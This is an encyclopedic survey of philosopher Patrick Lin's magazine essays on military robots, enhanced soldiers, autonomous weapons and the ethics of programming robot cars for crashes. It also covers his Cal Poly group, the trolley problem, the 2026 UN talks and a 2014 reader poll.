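# Patrick Lin's popular essays on robots and AI in The Atlantic, Wired and Forbes

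## Patrick Lin, the Cal Poly group and their writing for the public

Patrick Lin is a philosopher who works on the ethics of new technology. He teaches at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, where he founded and directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. Besides academic books and papers, he has written many magazine essays, often for The Atlantic, Wired and Forbes. Their subjects include military robots, drones, self-driving cars (Lin usually calls them robot cars) and the ethics boards that technology companies set up. In these essays, Lin introduces general readers to questions from moral philosophy, such as whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill, or whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash.

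Lin earned his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His Cal Poly Philosophy Department profile, *Patrick Lin*, lists a year as an ethics fellow at the US Naval Academy (2009–2010) and a year as a visiting associate professor in Stanford's School of Engineering (2013–2014). He is also an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society and a member of an expert group on autonomous weapons at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

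### The group, its funders and its interest in the press

The group began in 2007 with Lin and Keith Abney, a lecturer in the same department. Very few researchers in the United States studied technology ethics at the time, according to the Cal Poly College of Liberal Arts' *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* (2021). Ryan Jenkins, now associate director, joined in 2015. The group first studied nanotechnology, then the ethics of enhancing human bodies, and then robots, AI, cyberwarfare and policing. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group describes itself as a non-partisan think tank concerned with the risks, ethics and social effects of new technology, especially in security and defense.

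Most of the group's listed grants come from the US government. Of the fourteen that the Cal Poly Philosophy Department selects for Lin's profile, six are from the National Science Foundation and three from the military. The Office of Naval Research funded work on autonomous military robots from 2007 to 2009, and the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office is funding a project on the risks of military AI from 2024 to 2026. The listed private funders include the Greenwall Foundation, which gave a grant for work on enhanced soldiers, and Sony, which gave a research award, but no carmakers.

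The group lists media outreach as part of its work, alongside research and course development, and says it wants to reach policymakers, business and the broader public as well as academics. Lin's interviews suggest that timing is another reason. He told Tanner in *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, an article for Cal Poly's magazine, that American legislators rarely regulate in advance because "they want to see a victim first." He also said the group is often among the first to map a new field and that "we end up framing a research agenda" for others. If lawmakers wait for victims and academic journals are slow, a magazine essay is one of the few ways to raise a problem early with people who could act on it.

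Lin has also written about how philosophers can reach the public, in "Esse est Percipi: Public Relations for Philosophers," a chapter in McIntyre, McHugh and Olasov's *A Companion to Public Philosophy* (2022). The title applies George Berkeley's Latin phrase for "to be is to be perceived" to a discipline that few outsiders read. The chapter explains what public relations is and why philosophers need it, then covers ground rules for dealing with the media, interviews, and writing for the press. Lin had some standing to give this advice, since the American Philosophical Association had given him its op-ed award for public philosophy in 2015. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Selected news and articles* lists coverage in outlets ranging from National Public Radio and The Economist to Danish television and Costco's magazine for its members.

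### The main essays

The table gives the main essays on robots and AI, and two on enhanced soldiers that grew out of the same military research. Titles and dates follow the publication list of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. That list has no bylines, so the 2009 Forbes article is best credited to the group rather than to Lin alone. The outlet is also blank in the list for the Wired and Forbes pieces from February 2014 onward.

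| Date | Essay | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2009 | The Ethical War Machine | Forbes | Military robots |
| December 2011 | CIA/In-Q-Tel Briefing | The Atlantic | Robots in intelligence work |
| February 16, 2012 | More Than Human? | The Atlantic | Biologically enhanced soldiers |
| February 16, 2012 | The Big Robot Questions | Slate | Robot ethics in general |
| January 4, 2013 | Could Human Enhancement Turn Soldiers Into Weapons… | The Atlantic | Enhanced soldiers and the law of war |
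| April 15, 2013 | Pain Rays and Robot Swarms | The Atlantic | Defense Department war games |
| July 30, 2013 | The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars… | Wired | Robot cars and safety |
| October 8, 2013 | The Ethics of Autonomous Cars | The Atlantic | Robot cars, ethics and law |
| January 22, 2014 | What If Your Autonomous Car Keeps Routing You Past Krispy Kreme? | The Atlantic | Advertisers and a car's choice of route |
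| February 3, 2014 | Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board | Forbes | Company ethics boards |
| May 6, 2014 | The Robot Car of Tomorrow Might Just Be Programmed to Hit You | Wired | Programming a car for crashes |
| July 28, 2014 | What Google Cars Can Learn From Killer Robots | Forbes | Robot cars and military robots compared |
| August 18, 2014 | Here's a Terrible Idea: Robot Cars With Adjustable Ethics Settings | Wired | Letting owners choose a car's ethics |
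| April 20, 2015 | Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights? | The Atlantic | Autonomous weapons |
| July 1, 2016 | Is Tesla Responsible for the Deadly Crash on Auto-Pilot? Maybe. | Forbes | Blame for a fatal crash |
| April 3, 2017 | Robot Cars and Fake Ethical Dilemmas | Forbes | The use of imaginary crash cases |
| April 5, 2017 | Here's How Tesla Solves A Self-Driving Crash Dilemma | Forbes | A carmaker's approach to crashes |
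| October 15, 2018 | Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics? | Forbes | Sex robots and rules for robots |

### From report to article

Several of these pieces came out of longer, funded studies. In December 2008 Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) finished *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the Office of Naval Research that surveys robots on land, in the air, at sea and in space, then discusses ethics and the laws of war. Forbes published "The Ethical War Machine" six months later, in a special issue on AI.

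The gap between the group's reports and its popular essays soon shrank. The group dates its Greenwall Foundation report on enhanced soldiers, which Lin and Abney wrote with Maxwell Mehlman, to January 1, 2013. The Atlantic published the essay on the same subject on January 4.

By 2016 the group was releasing its reports and popular articles together. On September 26 it published *Ethics of Hacking Back*, a report for the National Science Foundation on whether victims of a cyberattack may hack the attacker's computers in return. Four articles came out the same day, so people who would never open a policy report could read one of its arguments in a few minutes. Their titles show how the group divided up the material. In one, for the World Economic Forum, it asked whether it is wrong for victims to hack back. In another, for the Council on Foreign Relations, it defended the practice as ethical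 in a "cyber frontier." In the third it drew lessons from zombie warfare, and in the fourth it set law and ethics aside to ask whether hacking back works.

Lin also drew on academic papers and talks for his essays. Lin, Fritz Allhoff and Neil Rowe published a paper on the ethics of cyberweapons in a computing journal in March 2012, and in June they asked in The Atlantic whether a just cyberwar is possible. The Atlantic essay drew a reply, "Cyberwarfare: No New Ethics Needed," which the Center for Internet and Society links to from its biography of Lin (Stanford CIS's *Patrick Lin*). Lin's December 2011 Atlantic essay followed a briefing he gave in November to In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, and his 2015 essay on killer robots came four days after his testimony at the United Nations in Geneva.

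Robot cars are the exception, because Lin wrote about them for the public before the funded research began. His first essays on them date from 2013, while the earliest car grant on the Cal Poly list, from the National Science Foundation, began in 2015. His main academic chapter on the subject also came out in 2015. Lin therefore worked out some of his ideas in the magazines first, rather than only summarizing finished work there, though this order doesn't prove that the essays brought in the grant.

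### Advising the people he writes about

Lin also advises organizations that build or buy the technology. In *Patrick Lin*, another Cal Poly magazine article, Lloyd reports that during his 2013–14 sabbatical at Stanford, Lin advised the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health, Google, Tesla, Nissan, State Farm Insurance and others on ethics. "We're something like the conscience of science and engineering," he told her.

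This work gives Lin access to the companies developing autonomous cars. In 2014 he spoke on the ethics of these cars at Nissan's research center on February 27, at Bosch on April 28 and at Tesla on April 29. Wired ran his essay about cars programmed to hit people a week after the Tesla talk, and a week after that he was at Google, explaining why the company should care about its effects on society. He could ask engineers what they found difficult about crash programming, while most philosophers writing about it had to guess.

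The obvious worry is whether Lin can fairly judge a company he advises or a military that pays for his research. Jenkins himself told Tanner that there is a "gold rush" for technology ethics in Silicon Valley, and that much of what people sell there is "ethics washing," meaning a show of concern with little analysis behind it. A respected adviser can make such a show look credible without intending to. Lloyd does not give the terms of Lin's advice, including whether it is paid, so the size of any conflict is hard to judge.

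The essays are some evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that people with access to companies will keep quiet about them. Lin's piece on Google's "mysterious" ethics board came out in the same academic year he advised Google. In 2016, two years after his talk at Tesla, he asked in print whether the company was to blame for a driver's death.

It is harder to rule out that the sponsorship influenced which questions were asked. The Navy report's chapter "Programming Morality" compares top-down methods, in which engineers write moral rules into a robot, with bottom-up methods, in which the robot learns from experience, and ends by discussing how best to program ethical robots. A navy that expects to use robots has every reason to want that answered. People who think nobody should build such machines will feel that the discussion should have started with whether to build them. Lin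 did take a more basic objection, about the right to life, to the United Nations in 2015, so the early sponsorship evidently did not fix his agenda permanently.

### Kitchens and classrooms, 2025 and 2026

The group has kept writing for the public, though on more domestic subjects. It studies robot cooks and AI in kitchens with a National Science Foundation grant that runs from 2022 to 2026. The news page of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists a September 2025 essay in the Prindle Post, an online ethics magazine, on robot kitchens and the meaning of food. It also lists workshops at the Vatican in May 2025 and in Singapore in May 2026. Weapons remain a subject, and a later version of the page includes an August 2026 Los Angeles Times article on United Nations warnings about killer robots.

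Lin's best-known subject of 2025 was AI in his own classroom. On August 7 he published *Why We're Not Using AI in This Course, Despite Its Obvious Benefits* on his Substack newsletter, for students in his technology ethics class. Lin (2025) grants that AI saves time and may matter in future jobs, but compares a university to a gym for the mind, where sending a robot in your place defeats the purpose. The essay also lists chatbots' failures at arithmetic and chess. That list has aged quickly, but the gym argument doesn't depend on it, because even a robot that lifts perfectly doesn't make its owner stronger.

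Lin (2025) published a follow-up, *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He said that the original essay had grown past 12,000 words and that he hoped students would accept the ban because they understood it. He also argued that if future workers need only know how to direct an AI, almost anyone can do the work and the pay will be miserable. One reader, Kenny Easwaran, accepted the gym comparison but drew a milder conclusion from it. He said that some gyms sensibly allow only free weights, while others have well-designed machines for muscles that are hard to train otherwise.

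### The trolley problem

Lin's essays on robot cars rely on a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five people are working on the track ahead and one person is working on the other. Most people think the driver should steer toward the one person.

Foot explained this by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody either way, and so should kill as few people as possible. A surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for the organs is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, and may not kill. Counting deaths can't explain the difference, because it would also allow the surgeon to kill, which hardly anyone accepts.

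The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson then made the case harder by giving the decision to a bystander at a switch instead of the driver. The bystander can let five people die without killing anyone, or throw the switch, which saves the five but kills one person. Many people still think that throwing the switch is permissible, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that killing is always worse than letting die. Some philosophers conclude that the distinction has no moral weight of its own and that only the outcome counts. Others keep the distinction and look for another difference between this case and the surgeon's case, such as whether the plan uses the victim's body as a means.

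If the distinction matters, the number of lives saved is not enough to justify a robot car swerving into one person to spare five. It is also unclear whether a programmer, who decides long before any emergency, is more like Foot's driver or Thomson's bystander.

### Ethics, law and policy

Lloyd describes Lin's field as the "ethics, law and policy" of future technologies, three subjects that are easily confused. Law concerns what current rules allow, require or forbid. Ethics concerns what people ought to do, whether or not a rule covers it. Policy concerns what a government, army or company should adopt as its general practice, given costs, enforcement and how people will respond.

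An example that Lin gave to Lloyd shows how legal, policy and ethical questions differ. He said some US Air Force pilots had to take amphetamines on long missions, though the drugs were illegal for everyone else. A lawyer could determine from statutes and regulations whether the Air Force may give pilots the drugs. Whether requiring them is good policy depends on facts, such as how many accidents tired pilots cause, how many pilots become addicted and whether they can still think clearly. Lin also asked whether enhancements take away the pilots' humanity. Statutes and accident records could not settle that question, and a practice that is legal and good policy might still be dehumanizing.

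Much of the law of war rests on moral reasoning, and Lin sometimes argues from what is legal to what is right. Discussing a microwave weapon that makes people feel as if their skin is burning, he told Tanner that international law generally forbids soldiers to target civilians, and that firing the device into a mixed crowd therefore "immediately seems unethical." He could not argue this way about most of the machines in his essays, because lawmakers had not yet considered them when he wrote.

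## Essays on drones, enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons

### The CIA briefing

*Drone-Ethics Briefing* (Lin, 2011) adapts for The Atlantic a talk Lin gave to In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. In-Q-Tel wanted to hear about ethical surprises beyond the familiar complaints about privacy and illegal assassination. Lin explains that public criticism can derail a program and make a country lose international support, and that many officials also wanted to do the right thing. The subject was also in the news because a CIA surveillance drone had just come down intact in Iran.

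Militaries usually justify robots by saying they can do dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, such as long patrols, work near toxic materials and clearing roadside bombs. Lin adds a fourth "D," dispassion. A robot feels no hatred, fear or fatigue, so it might commit fewer of the abuses that soldiers commit under stress, and it could record what the soldiers around it do. Lin credits this idea to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and notes that another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, doubts it. However, a dispassionate robot that carries out a criminal order is no better than an angry soldier, and this limit matters for the cases below.

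One of Lin's cases is a robot interrogator. A doctor who monitors a prisoner during a brutal interrogation faces a conflict between that role and the Hippocratic oath to do no harm. A robot could track the prisoner's vital signs just as well, give injections and even inflict pain in a more controlled way, without the malice that makes people go too far. Because the robot has sworn no oath, using it would remove the doctor's dilemma. Lin says he is not advocating this, and the case works better as a warning. The oath was never the main objection to torture, so replacing the doctor only removes someone who might have protested. Later in the essay, Lin lists torture among the legally doubtful acts that robots may tempt agencies to commit.

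In another case, an officer orders a robot to shoot, but the robot, which can see in the dark and through walls, identifies the target as a child. Lin asks whether it could refuse, and leaves the question open. If the robot must obey, its better sensors protect nobody, but if it may refuse, it can overrule its commanders, perhaps by mistake. Lin also reports the critics' complaint that robots struggle to tell a terrorist with a gun from a girl with an ice cream cone. A robot that poor at recognizing children shouldn't be firing at all, so the problem of refusal arises only with much better machines. Even for those, a partial solution is to let the robot hold its fire and report what it sees, leaving the officer to decide again.

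Better sensors also change what a commander ought to know. People tend to excuse an attacker who could not have known that a building was full of civilians. That excuse is weaker if a small robot could have looked inside first, and Lin asks whether an agency would be liable for failing to send one. The law already leans toward liability, since Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and cheap robots make more checks feasible. The duty can't be unlimited, though, because waiting for more information may let a dangerous target escape. Lin also points out that agencies may collect more data than they can analyze, and then take the blame for missing a warning in it.

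The essay is less reliable on a robot that never misses. Lin says that such a weapon may break a Red Cross rule against weapons that kill more than 25 percent of their victims in the field and 5 percent in the hospital. The Red Cross proposed figures like these as a test of excessive injury, but it cannot ban weapons. States do that by treaty. By 2015 Lin was calling the figures guidelines.

### Can a soldier be a weapon?

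Lin had told In-Q-Tel that a soldier with engineered strength might count as a biological weapon, because the Biological Weapons Convention does not require such a weapon to be a germ. In January 2013 he built an essay on this point, with the full title *Could Human Enhancement Turn Soldiers Into Weapons That Violate International Law? Yes* (Lin, 2013).

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013), the longer report on the same subject, gives several reasons for applying Article 36 to enhancements, even though a drug that keeps a soldier awake acts on the soldier and not on the enemy, and so looks like a matter for medical ethics. One reason is that living things can be weapons. If an army released a war rhinoceros in a city, people would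 reasonably object that it could not tell a child from a combatant. Another is that robots are weapons, and a soldier could in theory become a robot one body part at a time, starting with a knee. Since nobody can say which replacement turns the human into a weapon, the report suggests that it is simpler to count soldiers as weapons from the start.

This last step is weak, as the authors partly admit. Nobody can say exactly when a man losing his hair becomes bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others aren't. The simple solution also has an awkward result, because if every soldier is a weapon, Article 36 would seem to call for a legal review of ordinary recruits.

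In *No More Humans?*, a research outline on soldiers with brain-machine interfaces, Moulin presents the argument alongside its critics' replies. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner reply that the technology can be separated from the person, who does not become an object by using it. Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja say that a drugged soldier who still has free will is not a weapon, though a soldier whose implanted electrodes connect to a weapon system becomes part of a "means" of warfare. Their distinctions suggest that it would be better to review the drug or implant without changing the soldier's status. That review would still catch the most alarming example in *Enhanced Warfighters*, a hypothetical "berserker" drug that makes soldiers so vicious that they attack children.

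The argument about biological weapons is harder to dismiss. The convention forbids biological "agents" for hostile purposes but does not define "agent". Lin and colleagues point out that the text does not limit the term to microbes or toxins aimed at an enemy, as most people assume it does, and that steroids given to soldiers before a battle are biological substances with a military purpose. They want states to make the wording explicit. The "Yes" in the essay's title means only that some enhancement could break the law. They call the report's extreme examples fanciful and accuse no military of planning them.

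Lawyers are still working on the question. Sharma and Jha (2025) say in *Super Soldiers* that an augmented soldier may be a new means or method of warfare. Mahaseth (2026) asks in *Means Methods and Machines Classifying Tech Enabled Terror Under IHL and ICL* how Article 36 should apply when the instrument is partly human.

### A war game set in 2025

Three months after the enhanced-soldier essay, Lin (2013) published *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms*, an account of a war game in which the legal answer was the opposite. The Defense Department's Rapid Reaction Technology Office and the US Naval Academy sponsored the game, and Peter W. Singer, who wrote a well-known book on military robots, directed it. Lin withholds the speakers' names, as the meeting's rules required, and simplifies their disagreements.

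The main scenario is set in 2025, when a rogue state seems ready to use biological weapons against US allies. The players consider several responses, and Lin discusses each in terms of law, ethics and policy. He adds two cases outside that scenario, a pain ray for controlling crowds and an electromagnetic bomb for stopping warships.

| Option | Law | Ethics | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "counter-virus" that destroys the enemy's germs | Violates the Biological Weapons Convention | Perhaps permissible, as a kind of vaccination | Gives other states an excuse to use bioweapons |
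| Robot insects that spy and sabotage | Depends on whether this is a military or an intelligence operation | Unclear who answers for a robot that attacks a child | Invites similar attacks, but may be safer than open bombing |
| A commando unit with enhanced strength and wakefulness | Enhancements are not weapons, but the raid is a use of force | Doubts about consent, health and drug-induced rage | Sets a precedent, and the enemy may capture the soldiers |
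| A pain ray fired at a mixed crowd | Probably illegal, because it targets noncombatants | Better than shooting, if it is safe | May enrage people instead of calming them |
| An electromagnetic bomb that disables warships | Lawyers dispute whether it is a use of force | Better than explosives once war has begun | The heavily wired US military has the most to lose if it spreads |

The pain ray was a real device, the Active Denial System. It cost more than $100 million, and the military had never used it in a conflict. The legal ban on targeting noncombatants covers even nonlethal weapons that soldiers use for the targets' own good. Lin suggests that people might want to reconsider that rule if the device is truly safe. This is a more favorable view of the weapon than the one he gave Tanner.

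Lin offers no method for choosing when the three answers conflict, and a commander would still have to choose. He advises asking all three kinds of question early, before spending the money. The pain ray is only modest evidence for this advice because, by his own account, bad publicity did much of the damage, including made-up reports of injuries. It is hard to know whether an earlier ethics review would have prevented that.

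### Do killer robots violate human rights?

In April 2015 the German ambassador Michael Biontino invited Lin to testify about human rights at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that Biontino was chairing in Geneva. States held the meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Days later Lin (2015) published an adapted version of his testimony in The Atlantic, *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, which Defense One also ran.

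Lin sets aside the complaint that robots can't tell soldiers from civilians, since engineers may solve that problem. Even if the robots hit only lawful targets, they would still violate human rights. The law of war lets combatants kill each other, but Lin says the right to life in war is a right not to die arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely, and that it is ultimately about human dignity. Critics of autonomous weapons say dignity requires someone to hold accountable, a remedy for wrongful harm, and respect for the person killed, none of which machines can provide.

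Lin thinks that states could meet the first two requirements by assigning a responsible person in advance, though this might be unfair to that person. Respect is harder to require, because a machine can't grasp the seriousness of killing. But few soldiers reflect on the worth of an enemy each time they fire, and some act out of hatred. Nobody requires a bullet, a guided missile or a war dog to be respectful. Lin therefore calls it a "category mistake" to hold a tool to a standard that depends on a human capacity, and he warns against personifying the machines. If killing requires moral reflection, perhaps the designers, commanders and political leaders should do the reflecting.

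He also offers some support to critics of autonomous weapons. In 2006 a German court struck down a law that let the military shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and reduced their lives to numbers. Lin observes that a computer processes everyone as numbers, so a similar complaint could apply to autonomous weapons. However, the German ruling faulted lawmakers, who were capable of respect, so it is a stronger argument against the people who would hand the decision to a machine than against the machine itself.

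The Martens Clause of 1899 protects people in war under "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no treaty rule applies. Some experts use it to argue that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, like poison. Lin asks what makes a clean shot from a machine worse than a messy one from a person. Opinion surveys can show what the public conscience is, but majorities have supported racist policies. Lin says that without a sharper argument, the objection is only a "yuck factor," and that people once felt the same disgust at blood transfusions and organ transplants.

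Lin ends without supporting or rejecting a ban. He says that nobody can judge one confidently until "meaningful human control," "autonomy," dignity and the Martens Clause are clearer. The following month, an op-ed in The New York Times (2015) drew a workable distinction between drones, which fire when a person decides, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated. Yet Lin had told In-Q-Tel in 2011 that some robots on ships and on the borders of Israel and South Korea could already select and attack targets this way in automatic mode. A ban with that definition might cover defensive guns that navies already use. "Human control" is just as vague, since it could mean approving every shot or only being able to stop one. Lin adds that cyberweapons often attack and spread without control, so a rule based on control might have to cover them too.

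### Replies from supporters and opponents of a ban

Supporters of a ban can accept that a robot is a tool and still object. According to Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015), an op-ed against a ban, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says that allowing machines to make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line." The word "allowing" is important because, on this view, people do wrong by giving up the decision, whether or not the machine could have shown respect. A bullet is different because a person has already chosen its target. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* likewise concludes that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy, and undermine human dignity.

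This is a good answer to Lin's comparison with bullets, but it doesn't fully answer his suggestion that designers and commanders could do the moral thinking beforehand. Supporters still have to explain why approving a type of target in advance is not enough. They could answer that the person who approves it knows nothing about the particular people who will die, though the same is often true of artillery.

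*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, deals with the "yuck factor" differently. It treats nearly universal repugnance as the driving force of a movement and proposes human control as a new principle, which need not follow from existing law or philosophy. States can adopt new principles, but one that rests on repugnance needs some further reason to think that this repugnance is a better guide than the disgust at transfusions was.

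The best argument against a ban is Lin's fourth "D." Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and if machines made fewer such mistakes, more civilians would die under a ban. Reason's *Killer Robots* calls a ban on developing the weapons premature. Schmitt (2013), a law scholar answering an earlier Human Rights Watch report, opens with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. The remark also raises a difficulty for opponents of a ban, because it may be hard to say who is wielding an autonomous weapon. The argument about lives saved depends on how well the machines perform in real wars, which no philosophical argument can establish.

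### How readers received the essays

Longform selected the CIA briefing for its readers, and a discussion of it on the technology site Slashdot, *Philosopher Patrick Lin On the Ethics of Military Robotics*, ran to 146 comments. One reader there, Runaway1956, found Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots naive by comparison, and another defended Asimov. The Mind Hacks blog post *Ethics of the drone war* called the essay "long but engrossing" and picked out its questions about refusing orders and gathering intelligence. One commenter on the post was more concerned that the US was bombing Pakistan without being at war with it. Lin had mentioned the dispute over targeted killing only briefly because In-Q-Tel had asked for less familiar problems.

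Cohen, in *Ethical Concerns Of Technology That Enhances Soldiers Abilities*, listed the enhanced-soldier essay's four main questions for social workers and said that the essay "scared me to death." Al-Rodhan (2015), in *Future Wars*, took up the essay's example of an enhanced soldier who kills indiscriminately and asked whether to punish the soldier, the designer or the people who set the policy. The legal scholars whom Moulin discusses worked from the longer report, which Moulin cites instead of the magazine essay.

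### The UN talks in November 2026

The talks at which Lin testified are continuing. On November 21, 2026, after five days of negotiation in Geneva, the 128 states in the convention agreed to start developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some states rejected the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result "watered-down."

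Human control remains the central idea. During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase Lin wanted clarified in 2015. Three days after the decision, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control. Conference president Julien Thoeni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Every state in the convention must agree to the result, so a single country can block it. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention.

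## Essays on whom a robot car should hit

In his essays on robot cars, Lin takes up a problem much like the one he found in autonomous weapons, since a car may also kill someone when no person is deciding at that moment. Unlike a weapon, though, a car is not meant to hit anyone. In the abstract of a talk, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, Lin says that crashes will still happen and that carmakers understand this better than the public does. In his 2013 and 2014 essays, he asks what a car should do when it can no longer avoid a crash, and who is responsible for that decision.

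### Law, forethought and responsibility

Lin's October 2013 essay for The Atlantic, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, begins with a small branch sticking out over a highway. A human driver who sees no oncoming traffic drifts over the center line to get around the branch. A car that always obeys the rule against crossing a double yellow line might stop instead and cause the driver behind to run into it. Lin adds that a driver may be right to speed in an emergency, and that a car that followed every regulation might refuse to drive itself in daylight because of a broken headlight.

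In 2013 there was also very little law governing such cars. Bryant Walker Smith, then a law fellow at Stanford, had argued that automated cars were probably legal in the United States only because people may do whatever the law doesn't prohibit. He compared them to a time machine. No statute bans travel to the past, so an inventor would commit no crime by going there. Lin points out that she may still do something wrong if, by changing history, she harms people or prevents them from being born, so someone still has to decide what is right where no law applies.

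A programmer decides how a robot car will react in a crash long before the crash happens. People may forgive a driver who makes the split-second mistake of swerving into oncoming traffic rather than into a field on the other side. Lin writes that programmers "do have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes.

Programmers have more time than drivers to decide, which is a good reason to expect a better decision from them. But a driver can at least see who is in the road, while a programmer writes a rule for thousands of situations without knowing who will be in any of them. Programmers are responsible for having a defensible rule, but even that rule will sometimes lead to a death.

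In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a book chapter first published in 2015, Lin (2016) is harsher. He imagines a robot car waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind, so the car turns right, which would usually be sensible. The truck then hits the children. Lin says this might count as premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, and as gross negligence if not. But a programmer who writes a rule that prevents many injuries, knowing it will occasionally go wrong, doesn't intend the deaths, and overlooking a strange case isn't always grossly negligent. The example is more useful as a warning that an ordinary safety feature can harm people outside the car.

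The Atlantic essay ends with shorter questions about ownership, insurance and hacking. Lin suggests that a city bus may be less obligated to favor its passengers than a private car is to favor its owner. He also expects some drivers to cut in front of robot cars because they know the cars will brake.

### When the people who die are different people

Ten weeks earlier, in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013), Lin had asked Wired's readers whether saving enough lives settles the matter. He supposes a net saving of 16,000 lives a year, about half the US road deaths at the time. If robot cars prevented 17,000 deaths and caused 1,000 new ones, the net saving would still be 16,000, but 1,000 people would be dead who would otherwise have lived.

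A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would accept this exchange. When Smith put a similar case to his audiences, most people were unconcerned as long as more people were saved than killed. Lin is less comfortable, partly because it is hard to forecast everything a new technology will change.

Lin's later chapter touches on this question only in passing. He considers a car that brakes in every emergency, which would help in most cases and make a few worse. He questions whether the numbers are enough to justify such a policy, but he also advises the industry to tell people that they could become victims even if they never ride in a robot car, and that a greater overall good may justify this. He seems to regard the net benefit as a strong reason, but one that companies still have to defend in public.

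Whether fewer deaths overall are enough to justify robot cars depends on how each person's risk changes. If the cars make everyone safer, then everyone had a reason to want them in advance, including the few who later die in a new kind of crash. Airbags, for example, have killed some small children in minor crashes, but they have saved far more people, and engineers responded to the deaths by improving the airbags. If robot cars made passengers safer but cyclists less safe, however, the cyclists would still have a complaint even if total deaths fell.

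### Helmets, SUVs and targeting

In May 2014 Wired published Lin's "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You," about what he calls crash optimization. This means choosing the course likely to do the least harm when a crash is unavoidable. Lin uses examples to show who might object to this seemingly uncontroversial goal.

In Lin's best-known example, which he also uses in a book chapter, a car is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The choice makes little difference to the people in the car, but the rider without a helmet would probably die. A car that minimizes harm would therefore hit the rider with the helmet, who is worse off for having worn it.

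A robot car that has to hit another vehicle should hit the lightest one it can, such as a Mini Cooper instead of an SUV, if it is designed to put its own occupants first. If it is designed to put other people first, it should hit a Volvo SUV instead of a Ford Pinto, an old model notorious for exploding on impact. Lin thinks that putting other people first may be better legally and ethically, since whoever takes an autonomous car onto the road introduces the risk. But Volvo owners would then be more likely to be hit because they bought a safe car.

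Lin objects that this unfairly penalizes people for being responsible. He also worries that some riders might stop wearing helmets, and some buyers might avoid safe brands, so that they don't become preferred targets. The worry about incentives is weak if these crashes are as rare as Lin admits, because a helmet would protect its wearer in every other kind of crash. But people don't always reason so well. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that some cyclists already cite drivers' reactions to helmets as an excuse for not wearing one.

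Hitting the rider with the helmet is unfair regardless of how often such crashes happen. That doesn't prove the car should hit the other rider, who would probably die, while the one with the helmet might survive. But it does show that minimizing harm can't be the only principle. Lin makes the same point about people who think the unhelmeted rider deserves to be hit for being reckless. They too are thinking about justice and not only about the number of injuries.

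Lin says that a program that prefers to hit one kind of object "very much resembles a targeting algorithm." He made the military comparison in Forbes in July 2014, according to Cal Poly's *Current and Recent Funded Projects*, in "What Google Cars Can Learn From Killer Robots." In the chapter, he warns that carmakers who appear to ignore ethics could face a backlash like the campaign against killer robots.

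The comparison is only partly right. A soldier who fires at a target wants to hit it, while the programmer would be glad if the motorcyclist escaped. Lin explains this difference in the Atlantic essay using the trolley problem. Someone who diverts the trolley toward one person hopes that person escapes, but someone who pushes a large man onto the track to stop the trolley needs it to hit him. The helmeted rider is like the person on the side track. But the programmer has still picked out a class of people in advance, and those people can reasonably ask for a justification.

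### The 2014 reader poll

In July 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, polled readers of the robotics site Robohub on Lin's two cases. Robohub published an open invitation to vote in *Reader poll* (2014) and the results two weeks later in *Autonomous car poll* (2014).

| What the car should do | Two motorcyclists | SUV and compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and leave the victim to chance | 45% | 37% |
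| Choose at random | 3% | Not reported |
| Lack the ability to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the less protected person or vehicle | 10% | 3% |
| Hit the better protected person or vehicle | 2% | 20% |

The respondents chose to take part, and the published results don't give their number. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they show how some people with an interest in robots reacted to Lin's examples.

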